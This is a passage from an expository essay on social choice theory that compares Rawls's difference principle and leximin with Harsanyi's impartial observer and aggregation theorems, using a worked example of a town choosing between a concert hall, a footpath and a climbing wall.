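Leximin resembles the difference principle, which is part of Rawls's theory of justice. That theory requires that everyone have the same basic liberties and that offices and positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle then allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. In the simplest version, which Rawls uses in *Social unity and primary goods*, society should make the lifetime prospects of the least advantaged, measured in income and wealth, as good as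 possible.

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by comparing people's shares of primary goods, not by imagining their lives. These goods include basic liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers that come with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls thinks citizens of a free society will always have conflicting ideas of a good life, so they need a standard that everyone can check without examining anybody's state of mind. He intends the standard only for judging a society's main institutions, so it would give little guidance to a town choosing between a footpath and a climbing wall.

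Arrow therefore called it ironic that the theorems of social choice theory lead to a principle very like Rawls's, but one that uses the utilities Rawls wanted to avoid.

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a review of Rawls's book, Arrow (1973) doubted that primary goods get rid of the problem of comparing people. Two people with the same income count as equally well off, even if one is content with water and soy flour and the other is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. That may seem right, but the same measure also ignores the needs of a haemophiliac who requires about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. To take account of this, Rawls would have to add health to the list and decide how much wealth a given amount of health is worth. People disagree about that for the same reasons that their utilities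 differ.

Judging policies by the goods people have can also conflict with what everybody wants. Rawls acknowledged a proof by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that the simplest version of the difference principle is incompatible with the Pareto principle. For instance, everyone might prefer a society with shorter working hours in which the poorest earn a little less. Rawls didn't think the conflict was serious, because the Pareto principle has only a subordinate place in his theory.

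Strasnick presented his theorem as a proof of the difference principle. In *A Letter from John Rawls* (2016), the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff recalls publishing a refutation. Wolff thought Strasnick had borrowed Arrow's framework, which uses only ordinal preferences, without noticing that Rawls implicitly relies on cardinal utility. On this view, Strasnick's premises were empty when interpreted correctly. Rawls replied to Wolff in 1977 that he thought the theorems were correct but badly presented. He added that four or five such proofs were in circulation and that "it's hard to know what their real significance is."

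Wolff's objection doesn't seem to threaten the proofs described above, because leximin never uses the size of a gain. It is stronger against Rawls's own theory. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that his principle needs only ordinal judgements, but Wolff replies that combining several primary goods into one index requires cardinal utility. Rawls's puzzlement is also understandable, because the theorems support giving priority to people with the lowest welfare, and they support his principle only if shares of primary goods measure welfare, which he never claimed. He based his own case on what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, and philosophers still disagree about that. Johan Gustafsson argues that they wouldn't choose the difference principle, and *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that they would.

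### Small gains and large losses

Economists soon noticed that maximin lets any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweigh any loss to people who are better off, as long as the losers don't fall below that person's level. Leximin has the same consequence. Arrow imagines medical procedures that barely keep some patients alive, with little satisfaction, and are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require society to pay for these procedures.

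In his later paper, Arrow states the objection in terms of continuity. Suppose the town could improve the footpath so that Ben rises from 5 to 9. If Ana stays at 4, leximin ranks the improvement above leaving the path alone. If she falls to 3.99, leximin ranks it below, even if a million other residents gain as much as Ben. Arrow thinks that a small enough loss shouldn't reverse the ranking. He argues that we can call a loss small even when only the order of welfare levels matters, because we can describe small changes in the goods people receive, such as a slightly narrower path, without measuring welfare. No rule meets the conditions that led to leximin and also makes society's ranking continuous in this sense.

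Arrow's practical example is saving for the future. We usually expect later generations to be better off than we are, so under a maximin rule we would save nothing for them. But if an investment gives them much more than it costs us, most people think we should make at least part of it.

Rawls knew of the general objection and replied that such cases wouldn't arise in practice. He assumed that society is close-knit, so that when the prospects of the better off improve, those of the worst off improve too. One reason is that higher pay can cover the cost of training and encourage better work. Arrow found this assumption clearly false on the face of it, since a government can cut taxes on high incomes and welfare payments at the same time. He accepted that society becomes close-knit when taxes are so high that they discourage work and reduce revenue, because cutting them then helps the poor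 as well. But if everyone's welfare always rose together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, and Rawls would have no practical reason to prefer one to the other.

Sen offers a better defence. The complaint that Ana gains little and Ben loses a lot compares the sizes of two changes in welfare. If the town can compare only levels, it can't state the complaint. Sen says the complaint has less force the vaguer our idea of differences in welfare is.

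Sen's defence works for two people only if we know nothing about the size of gains and losses. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow comparisons between people, it is most natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains. Harsanyi argues that cardinal utility and level comparisons together fix the units, which also supports comparing gains. Arrow can therefore use Sen's defence, because he was reluctant to go beyond ordinal utility, but someone who trusts people's preferences between gambles cannot. The defence also doesn't help when there are very many losers, because we can count people without measuring how much each one loses.

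A rule can favour the worse off without giving them absolute priority. Arrow describes a family of such rules, which score each policy by

W = (Σ Uᵢ^(−a))^(−1/a)

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and a is a positive number. The larger a is, the more weight the rule gives to low utilities, and as a grows without limit, W approaches the lowest utility. If we treat the numbers in the town's table as real quantities again, the scores are:

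| Value of a | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 3.12 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 3.00 |

For any fixed value of a, substantial gains to enough people can outweigh a sufficiently small loss to Ana. This seems closer to what most people believe about the medical case and about saving. But the wall ranks narrowly above the footpath when a is 1, and below it when a is 2, so the town would need a reason for choosing one value over the other. It would also need numbers that show more than the order of levels.

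## Ranking policies by an equal chance of being anyone: the impartial observer theorem

Leximin does not depend on the size of the gaps between the table's numbers. Those gaps have a meaning if the observer can rank identity lotteries, which are imagined gambles over which person one will be. Harsanyi based his argument for utilitarianism on one such lottery. He held that one policy is morally better than another if an impartial observer would rather have an equal chance of being each person under the first policy than under the second.

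Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gives the example of a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official at best. This is only a personal preference, but he would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either. Since people usually know their position, Harsanyi asks them to make a serious effort to disregard it. Everyone then has two sets of preferences, personal and moral, which can conflict. Ana personally prefers the concert hall but may morally prefer the climbing wall.

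### Vickrey's version

If n people have incomes x₁ to xₙ, Vickrey's chooser, who doesn't know which income they will get, values the distribution at

(1/n) × (v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ))

where v is the chooser's own vNM utility for income. This looks utilitarian, but every chooser may have a different v.

Suppose a community of two can either pay each member $40,000 or pay one $16,000 and the other $81,000. One chooser's utility is the square root of income in thousands. Her expected utility is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 for the unequal distribution and about 6.3 for the equal one, so she picks the unequal one. A more cautious chooser, whose utility is the logarithm (base 10) of income in thousands, gets 1.56 for the unequal distribution and 1.60 for the equal one, so he picks the equal one. They disagree even though both are equally ignorant of their place, so Vickrey has to assume that everyone has the same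 attitude to risk.

Harsanyi's version doesn't need that assumption, because the observer judges each position by the tastes of the person in it. Each person's row of the table can therefore reflect their own tastes, such as Ana's caution or Ben's boldness. But the observer has to compare being Ana with being Ben, which Vickrey's chooser didn't have to do.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Write L(x) for the identity lottery that gives a 1/n chance of each of the positions (x, 1) to (x, n). Mongin's reconstruction of the theorem has four assumptions:

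- Expected utility: each observer's preferences between gambles over positions satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Equal chance: an observer morally ranks x at least as high as y exactly when he or she finds L(x) at least as good as L(y).
- Acceptance: an observer ranks (x, j) and (y, j) as person j ranks x and y.
- Uniformity: all observers have the same preferences between gambles over positions.

The proof takes a few lines:

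1. By the vNM axioms, some function v gives each position a number such that the observer ranks gambles over positions by their expected value.
2. L(x) gives every position the same chance, so its value is (1/n) × (v(x, 1) + … + v(x, n)).
3. By acceptance, v(x, j) ranks the policies exactly as person j does. It can therefore serve as j's utility, u(x, j).
4. By equal chance, the observer's moral ranking of policies follows the values of these lotteries. The moral value of x is therefore W(x) = (1/n) × (u(x, 1) + … + u(x, n)), the average of everyone's utility.
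5. By uniformity, the same v works for every observer, so they all have the same moral ranking.

In the town, n is 2:

| | Utility of being Ana | Utility of being Ben | Value of an equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert hall (x) | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Footpath (y) | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Climbing wall (z) | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The observer ranks the wall first, the hall second and the footpath last, whereas leximin ranks the footpath first. For someone equally likely to be Ana or Ben, switching from the footpath to the wall means a 50% chance of losing 1 and a 50% chance of gaining 4. An observer who follows the vNM axioms will accept that switch.

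### What each assumption contributes

The averaging comes from the vNM axioms. An observer who ranked identity lotteries by their worst outcome could satisfy the other three assumptions and would choose the footpath. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk likewise trace the sum in utilitarianism mainly to expected utility theory, and through it to the laws of probability.

Acceptance connects the observer's numbers to what Ana and Ben want, but how tightly depends on what it covers. In Mongin's version it covers only policies whose results are certain, and so it fixes only the order of each person's numbers. An observer could raise Ana's footpath from 4 to 8 without changing her ranking, and the footpath would then come first with an average of 6.5. The economists John Weymark and Edi Karni use a stronger framework that also includes outcome lotteries, which are real gambles over what happens to a given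 person. Ana's own attitude to gambles then fixes her footpath at 4, once the observer has put the hall at 9 and the wall at 3 for her. (Whether numbers obtained in this way measure Ana's welfare is a separate question.)

The observer still has to place each resident's scale on the common one. We can see the effect by going back to the residents' own scales, which run from 0 to 1. In those units, the observer's formula is

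W = 3 × Ana's utility + 3.5 × Ben's utility + 2.5

The 2.5 is the same for every project, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But Ben's utility has a larger weight than Ana's, even though the observer has the same chance of being either. If the observer doubled the numbers in Ben's row of the table, his weight would rise to 7, and the chances would still be equal. So equal chance gives equal weight to the numbers in the observer's table, but the comparisons used to make the table determine how much Ben's gains count against Ana's losses.

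Unequal chances change the weights on the table's numbers. The hall ranks above the wall once the chance of being Ana exceeds 7/13, or about 54%.

Without uniformity, the proof stops at its fourth step. Mongin calls the result the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem, because each observer ranks policies by an average from their own table. Clara, who halves Ben's numbers, gets 5 for the hall, 3.25 for the footpath and 3.75 for the wall. She followed Harsanyi's procedure as faithfully as David did with the original table, but she would build the hall. Mongin notes that Harsanyi's formal account can give the impression that the other three assumptions are enough.

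### Average and total utility

The theorem yields an average because the observer is certain to be exactly one person, so the chances of being each person add up to 1 and each chance shrinks as the population grows. According to Mongin, Vickrey thought of the result as a sum. Harsanyi points out that the average and the sum rank policies the same way when the number of people is fixed, and that their rankings can differ only for questions such as population policy.

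Suppose the town builds the wall and could also build a house in which a couple would raise a child, Gita, who would otherwise never exist. Her life would go well, at a level of 4, and nobody else would be affected. The total would rise from 12 to 16, but the average would fall from 6 to 5.3. A town that maximised the average would count her birth as making things worse, although it would harm no one.

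If the town uses the total instead, its ranking can depend on where the zero of the scale is. Subtracting 5 from every number in the table leaves all comparisons between Ana, Ben and Gita the same. But the total is now 2 without Gita and 1 with her, so the total is also higher without her. To use the total for populations of different sizes, the town has to know which level of welfare makes a life neither worth adding nor worth avoiding, and the observer's preferences between positions don't supply that level. The average doesn't need such a zero, because subtracting 5 from everyone's number lowers every average by 5.

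One could try to rank policies by total welfare by changing the lottery. The observer would have a one-third chance of being Gita even if she is never born, and never existing would be worth 0. On the original numbers, the wall is then worth 12/3 = 4 without Gita and 16/3 ≈ 5.3 with her, so the observer favours her birth. But the observer now has to compare Ben's life with no life at all, and there is no position (z, Gita) to imagine if the town builds the wall without the house.

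Averaging also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom that life can't affect. If the observer might be anyone who ever lives in the town, the average includes the dead. Suppose ten earlier residents had lives at level 2. Gita's birth would then raise the average from 2.67 to 2.77 and count as an improvement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention this problem, usually called the "Egyptology" objection, which is that a couple deciding whether to have a child shouldn't need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The objection seems strong, but it doesn't affect the choice between the hall, the footpath and the wall, since the same two people live in the town whichever it builds.

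### Rawls's objection to probabilities

In the original position, Rawls's version of the choice under ignorance, people may not use probabilities. Rawls saw "no objective grounds" there for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. A course handout from Pomona College (2015) quotes this passage and a later one, in which Rawls says that a condition for using maximin is that the choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.

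According to Harsanyi, Rawls objected to using any probabilities that don't rest on evidence. But he accepted that if people in complete ignorance use probabilities at all, it is reasonable to make them equal, a rule known as the principle of indifference.

Harsanyi replied that the alternative, maximin, is much worse. Suppose someone in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst possible outcome of flying is a fatal crash, so under maximin they should stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the job. People who lived by this rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought a rule so irrational in ordinary life couldn't be rational in the original position.

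He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose a person is offered one of two bets for free, the first paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the second paying $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. Taking the first means acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least 1/2, and taking the second means acting as if it is at most 1/2.

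This is a good argument against refusing to use probabilities, but it doesn't show that they should be equal. Mongin notes that Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by personal probabilities, have always disagreed about the principle of indifference. Their main theorems show that a rational person acts on some set of probabilities, but don't determine which. Harsanyi's appeal to Bayesian theory also creates a technical problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that his utilitarian theorems don't extend well to Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which most economists treat as standard. In that version, a person's probabilities come from their preferences instead of being given in advance.

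Harsanyi added that people who follow maximin act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person. In the town example, this is true only if who the observer expects to be depends on the project. No fixed chance of being Ana makes the footpath the best project, because it is never worth more than 5, while the better of the hall and the wall is always worth more than 5.7. To choose the footpath by expected utility, the observer would have to expect to be Ben if the town builds the hall and Ana if it builds anything else. It is therefore fairer to say that a follower of maximin rejects the vNM axioms than that they simply overestimate the chance of being a particular person, and the Chicago example is the more relevant criticism.

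Rawls also thought that a choice made by maximin would be easier to justify to other people, including one's descendants. Harsanyi thought the reverse, because if the original position had been a historical event, someone who now went without a life-saving drug could complain that an ancestor had voted to give the worst off too much priority. But a descendant at the bottom of society could equally complain that an ancestor had gambled with their life for a higher average, so this exchange doesn't seem to favor either side.

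### What an equal chance assumes

Ignorance also doesn't determine which possibilities should be equally likely. Suppose ten residents are in Ana's position under every project and only Ben is in his. If the observer has an equal chance of being each person, the hall is worth 8.4 and the wall 3.5. An observer who knew only that there were two kinds of position might give each kind a chance of 1/2, and the wall would again rank higher, by 6 to 5.5. Harsanyi clearly meant an equal chance of being each person, but an observer has to know how many people are in each position to apply that rule.

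Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, doubts that people in the original position could know this. They are choosing principles for a whole society, and the size of each social class would depend on those principles and on how later governments applied them, for instance through light or steep taxes. To predict the classes that would result from maximising average utility, they would need to know how people weigh pay against leisure and how prone people are to envy.

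Weithman criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose own theory of distribution also relies on an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak argues that if we could find out the class sizes, we would have no reason to hide them, because knowing them wouldn't tempt anybody to favour their own interests. Weithman answers that besides impartiality, Rawls wanted principles that hold for people simply as moral persons, and a choice that depended on the details of one economy wouldn't produce them. This reply convinces only someone who shares Rawls's aim. It also has little force against the town's observer, who is choosing a single project for two known people.

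Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about probabilities because their models rest on different moral ideals, not because of a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. This seems right about the assumption of equal chances, since decision theory covers how observers should use their probabilities, but the reason for making those probabilities equal has to come from elsewhere.

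Harsanyi changed his account of what justifies assuming an equal chance of being anyone. In 1955, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he wrote that ranking by average utility follows from rationality "without any additional ethical postulates". Twenty years later, he allowed in a footnote that the equal-chance assumption could be either an application of the principle of indifference or the purely moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight.

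Mongin argues that if equal chance is a moral principle, it "begs too much of the conclusion", because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms have already supplied the weighted sum. The only substantial step left is to base moral judgements on comparisons that respect each person's own preferences when ranking positions.

Treating equal chance as a claim about ignorance has its own problem, because Harsanyi's observer knows what causes people's preferences. Mongin suggests that such an observer might also know how common each set of causes is, and use those frequencies as probabilities. If influences like Ben's are rarer than influences like Ana's, Ben's interests would then count for less than hers. Few people would accept that rarity as a moral reason to build the hall, which suggests that equal chance appeals to people mostly because of the moral principle.

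## Reaching a weighted sum without an imagined observer: the aggregation theorem

In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi gave another argument for adding up utilities, in which nobody has to imagine being anybody else. It uses only outcome lotteries, such as a coin toss that decides whether the town builds the concert hall or the climbing wall. The argument, known as the aggregation theorem, has three assumptions:

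- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Society's ranking of gambles also satisfies them.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society. If somebody also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

Society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

The third assumption extends the Pareto principle to gambles, which makes the principle much stronger. The ordinary principle doesn't rank any two of the town's projects. But in the table, a coin toss between the hall and the wall is worth 6 to Ana and 5.5 to Ben, while the footpath is worth only 4 and 5. Both prefer the toss, so society must too. Under the vNM axioms, the toss can't be better than the footpath unless the hall or the wall is also better than the footpath. The town therefore can't put first the footpath, which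 leximin ranked first.

### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem by comparing a gamble in which two people win together with a gamble in which exactly one of them wins. Suppose the town can give Ana a year's concert pass, a single concert ticket or nothing, and can give Ben the same options for climbing. On each person's scale, nothing is worth 0 and a pass is worth 1. A ticket is worth 1/2 to Ana and 1/4 to Ben.

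Society's scale runs from 0, if neither resident gets anything, to 1, if both get passes. Suppose that in society's ranking, a pass for Ana alone is exactly as good as a 40% chance of passes for both, with nothing for either otherwise. A pass for Ana alone then has the value 0.4. Suppose a pass for Ben alone has the value 0.6.

1. Ana is indifferent between a ticket and a 1/2 chance of a pass. If Ben gets nothing in either case, he is indifferent too, so society must be. A ticket for Ana alone is therefore worth 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 to society.
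2. By the same reasoning, a ticket for Ben alone is worth 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15.
3. Now compare two ways of using a coin to hand out tickets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both get tickets | Neither does |
| Separately | Only Ana gets one | Only Ben gets one |

4. Each resident has a 1/2 chance of a ticket under either method. Both are indifferent between the methods, so society must be.
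5. The separate method is worth (0.2 + 0.15)/2 to society. The other is worth half the value of tickets for both, so tickets for both must be worth 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35.

If we replace the tickets with passes, the same comparison shows why 0.4 and 0.6 have to add up to 1. In general, society's utility is 0.4 times Ana's plus 0.6 times Ben's.

The proof assumes that the town can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out. It isn't true of the town's projects, since a hall for Ana is also a hall for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this exception is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible.

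Other proofs drop the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. If the town could build only the hall or the wall, weights of 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben would rank every gamble exactly as weights of 2 and 1 do. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explain that the weights are unique if, for each person, there is a pair of gambles between which everyone but that person is indifferent. Such pairs exist when the footpath is also an option. For example, Ben is indifferent between the footpath and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of the wall and a 4/7 chance of the hall, but Ana prefers the gamble.

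The weights are positive only because of the last part of the Pareto assumption. Harsanyi's original version required only that society be indifferent whenever everybody is. A town that maximised Ana's utility minus Ben's would meet that requirement.

### The undetermined weights

The theorem doesn't say how large each person's weight should be. Here are the totals for the town under three pairs of weights, with each resident's utilities running from 0 to 1:

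| Ana's weight, Ben's weight | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.02 | 2 |

All three rankings satisfy every assumption of the theorem, and the middle row has no special claim to be impartial. If we double Ben's utilities in the last row to 0, 6/7 and 2 and halve his weight to 1, the totals stay the same, but both residents now have a weight of 1. Equal weights are therefore not a sign of impartiality unless Ana's and Ben's utilities are expressed in a common unit.

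Writers have disagreed about what this implies. Broome once wrote that the theorem assumes we can compare people's welfare, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive the comparisons from a social ranking we judge fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor implies them. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial judge acts as if they compared people's utilities, much as a rational person acts on some set of probabilities. This seems right as a description, but it doesn't help a town that hasn't yet decided how to act.

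Extended sympathy could supply what is missing, and comparisons of levels are enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If the observer's table is right about levels, Ana at 9 with Ben at 3 is exactly as good as Ana at 3 with Ben at 9. On the scales from 0 to 1, levels 9 and 3 are 1 and 0 for Ana, and 1 and 1/7 for Ben. Ana's weight plus 1/7 of Ben's must therefore equal Ben's weight, so the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is 6 to 7. The impartial observer's formula has the same ratio, so the town gets the same ranking.

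Sen objected that a proper derivation of utilitarianism should let us choose the weights independently of the utilities. Mongin (1994) quotes his demand and answers it with a version of the theorem in which people's utility functions can vary. In their later paper, d'Aspremont and Mongin keep everyone's preferences fixed but let the numbers representing them vary. They require society's ranking to depend only on the numbers, and to stay the same if people exchange numbers, which makes all the weights equal. But Ben's 1 now counts as much as Ana's 1, so the choice of scale for each resident determines how much that resident's preferences count, as the weights did before.

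Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the scales from further axioms instead of from comparisons of welfare. In their example, four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, while a fifth child would die under the first plan and recover under the second. Counting preferences favours the first plan by four to one. To see why this is wrong, a planner has to know how much the difference between the plans matters to each child compared with other differences. Peitler and Schlag show that two slightly different sets of axioms both lead to setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, with one set considering only the available options and the other all possible options.

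If only available options count, a proposal that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone suggests a car park. Ana likes it exactly as little as the wall, and Ben dislikes it so much that the hall is halfway between it and the wall for him. The hall is now worth 1/2 to Ben instead of 0, so it beats the wall by 1.5 to 1. Counting all possible options avoids this problem but still builds in a comparison between Ana's and Ben's units of welfare.

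### Agreement based on different beliefs

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities, as people usually do about a coin toss. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who disagree about who would win a duel between them. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he values the duel at 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 and wants to fight. Under the Pareto assumption, society must approve of the duel, although both men want it only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances.

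In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreement gives society no reason to act. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their backward way of life, and the others because they expect that way of life to survive. Mongin holds that a preference matters only because of the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. He extends the criticism to cases where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Ana and Ben might be such a case, since she wants the coin toss for the chance of a hall and he wants it for the chance of a wall. But the two-person proof doesn't rely on conflicting reasons. Each resident is indifferent between the two ways of handing out tickets because their own chance of a ticket is the same under both.

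Differing beliefs also cause a logical problem. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) describes a companion theorem showing that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility and society respects unanimous preferences, they must all assign the same probabilities to everything. People rarely do, so the theorem's assumptions usually can't all be true.

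Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under this restriction, society's utility is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. If both duellists' beliefs count equally, society assigns each man a 50% chance of winning and can reject the duel.

Even shared probabilities can mislead, as Mongin shows with an example. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, while someone who drew a black ball says 90%. If both say 10%, anyone who hears both answers can work out that both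 balls were white and the number is certainly even, but averaging the estimates would still give 10%. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own.

A society could instead respect unanimous preferences only when they are about final outcomes. Broome takes this proposal seriously but doubts that we can separate outcomes from gambles. For example, how much someone wants a swim with friends depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on the chance of drowning, so even these apparent outcomes involve gambles. He allows that complete possible worlds might count as outcomes.

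### What is good for people

Broome restates the theorem in terms of good rather than preference. He replaces "Ana prefers" with "is better for Ana", and "society prefers" with "is better overall". The Pareto assumption becomes the claim that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. The conclusion is that overall good is a sum of utilities that represent each person's good.

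In *Weighing goods* (1991), Broome calls the usual Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid", because it connects what people prefer with what is good. He thinks we should connect either preferences with what ought to happen, as democracies do, or each person's good with the general good. Mongin draws a similar distinction and gives the example of smokers, who may prefer to continue although stopping would be better for them. If everyone in a town preferred to keep smoking, it wouldn't follow that the town was better off with smoking.

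The restatement also deals with the duel. Broome holds that judging how good a gamble is for people already presupposes one set of probabilities, the same for everyone, so the duel isn't good for a man just because he is overconfident. This removes disagreement about probabilities from the theorem, though a town using the result would still have to decide which probabilities were correct.

Broome's technical results in the 1990 paper support the same choice. He tested the theorem in a form of expected utility theory that excludes artificial gambles, such as letting a coin decide tomorrow's weather. The preference version of the theorem needs very strong assumptions there, one of which implies that some prospect is as bad for one person as a nuclear war but leaves everybody else indifferent. The goodness version needs only the much weaker assumption that for each person some prospect matters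 to that person alone.

The restated theorem doesn't depend on any theory of welfare, as Broome (2015) stresses in *General and Personal Good*, so hedonists can use it as well as preference-satisfaction theorists. But both must still find the weights and show separately that the utilities measure amounts of welfare.

The restatement also fails to satisfy someone who cares about equality. Handing out tickets together leaves Ana and Ben equal however the coin lands, while handing them out separately always leaves one of them without a ticket. An egalitarian may prefer the first method even though the two are equally good for each resident. *Prioritarianism for prospects* defends a related objection from the priority view, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. It argues that supporters of this view can accept that individual utility measures welfare but should reject the theorem's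 assumption about uncertain prospects.

Followers of leximin can make a similar argument about the town. Once the coin has landed, someone will be at 2 or 3, whereas the footpath would have kept everyone at 4 or above. This is a consistent reason to refuse the toss, but accepting it means overruling both residents, who agree about the odds and would each rather take the chance.

### People who cannot decide

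The vNM axioms also require that everyone can compare any two gambles. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop this requirement. They represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions, and the person finds one gamble at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

Suppose Ana can't decide whether the footpath is worth 1/6 or 2/3 on her scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the footpath's total is either 0.60 or 1.10, compared with 1 for the hall. A 2015 theorem by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon shows that under the Pareto principle, every utility function society uses must be a weighted sum of functions that people hold. But society may ignore some of those functions. It could drop the one that gives the footpath 2/3 and rank the hall above the footpath,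 as if Ana had settled on 1/6.

To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that if nobody thinks one gamble at least as good as another, society must not think so either. The principle applies, for instance, when some people prefer the second gamble and the rest can't decide. They prove that society must then have a weighted sum for every combination of people's utility functions, provided that all the functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes. (The town would meet this condition if it had a fourth option that both residents liked least.) Society has to keep both of Ana's values and, with equal weights, reserve judgement between the hall and the footpath. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can differ between combinations.

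Beliefs can be incomplete too, with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) explains that under the Pareto principle, society's range must lie within the ranges of everyone with positive weight. If Ana thinks the chance that a new hall will pay for itself is between 30% and 50%, Ben thinks it is between 40% and 60%, and both have positive weight, society can use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. The duellists' beliefs don't overlap, so a society that respected all their unanimous preferences would have to give at least one of them no weight.

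## Whether the numbers in the sum measure welfare

Harsanyi called both of his theorems utilitarian because each ends with a sum of utilities. But utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and Ana's vNM utilities only describe which gambles she would accept. Someone could agree with every step of both proofs and still doubt that the numbers measure how much good the concert hall would do her. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome called this "the standard objection". Mongin and Pivato stress that it is a technical objection, separate from the moral ones, so supporters of utilitarianism can raise it as easily as critics.

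The doubt applies even to Ana alone, before anyone compares her with Ben. On her vNM scale, the step from the footpath to the hall (4 to 9) is five times as large as the step from the wall to the footpath (3 to 4), whatever zero and unit we choose. The gain in her welfare may or may not be five times as large.

### Sen's point and Weymark's reminder

Sen raised the objection in the 1970s. He accepted that vNM utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but denied that anyone has to use them to discuss welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes his complaint that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" that social welfare could be the sum of.

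Ana might turn down an even bet of $1,000 because losing would hurt her more than winning would help, or because she dislikes risk itself. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that these two influences on a person's attitude to risk are independent, although economists commonly think that expected utility theory ties them together. If the two are independent, we can't infer the size of a gain in welfare directly from Ana's choices.

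Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, added that the vNM axioms are only about the order in which someone ranks gambles. They guarantee that some set of numbers ranks gambles by their averages, but they don't require us to use those numbers. For example, a coin toss between the hall and the footpath has a vNM utility of 6.5 for Ana, the average of 9 and 4. If we replace all her numbers, including those for gambles, with their logarithms, they still rank every gamble correctly, but the toss's new number, ln 6.5, isn't the average of ln 9 and ln 4.

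In general, we can describe each person by wᵢ = gᵢ(uᵢ) instead of uᵢ, where gᵢ is any increasing function. The social ranking that used to be the sum of the uᵢ then becomes

W = h(Σ gᵢ⁻¹(wᵢ))

where gᵢ⁻¹ reverses gᵢ, and h is any increasing function. Every policy keeps its place in the ranking, but W is no longer a plain sum of the numbers that describe people. Weymark concluded that it has no significance whether the social formula is a sum, since this depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

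Any good reason for preferring numbers that average correctly would answer Weymark's point, but to answer Sen's, the reason would also have to show that those numbers measure welfare.

### If welfare were the logarithm of utility

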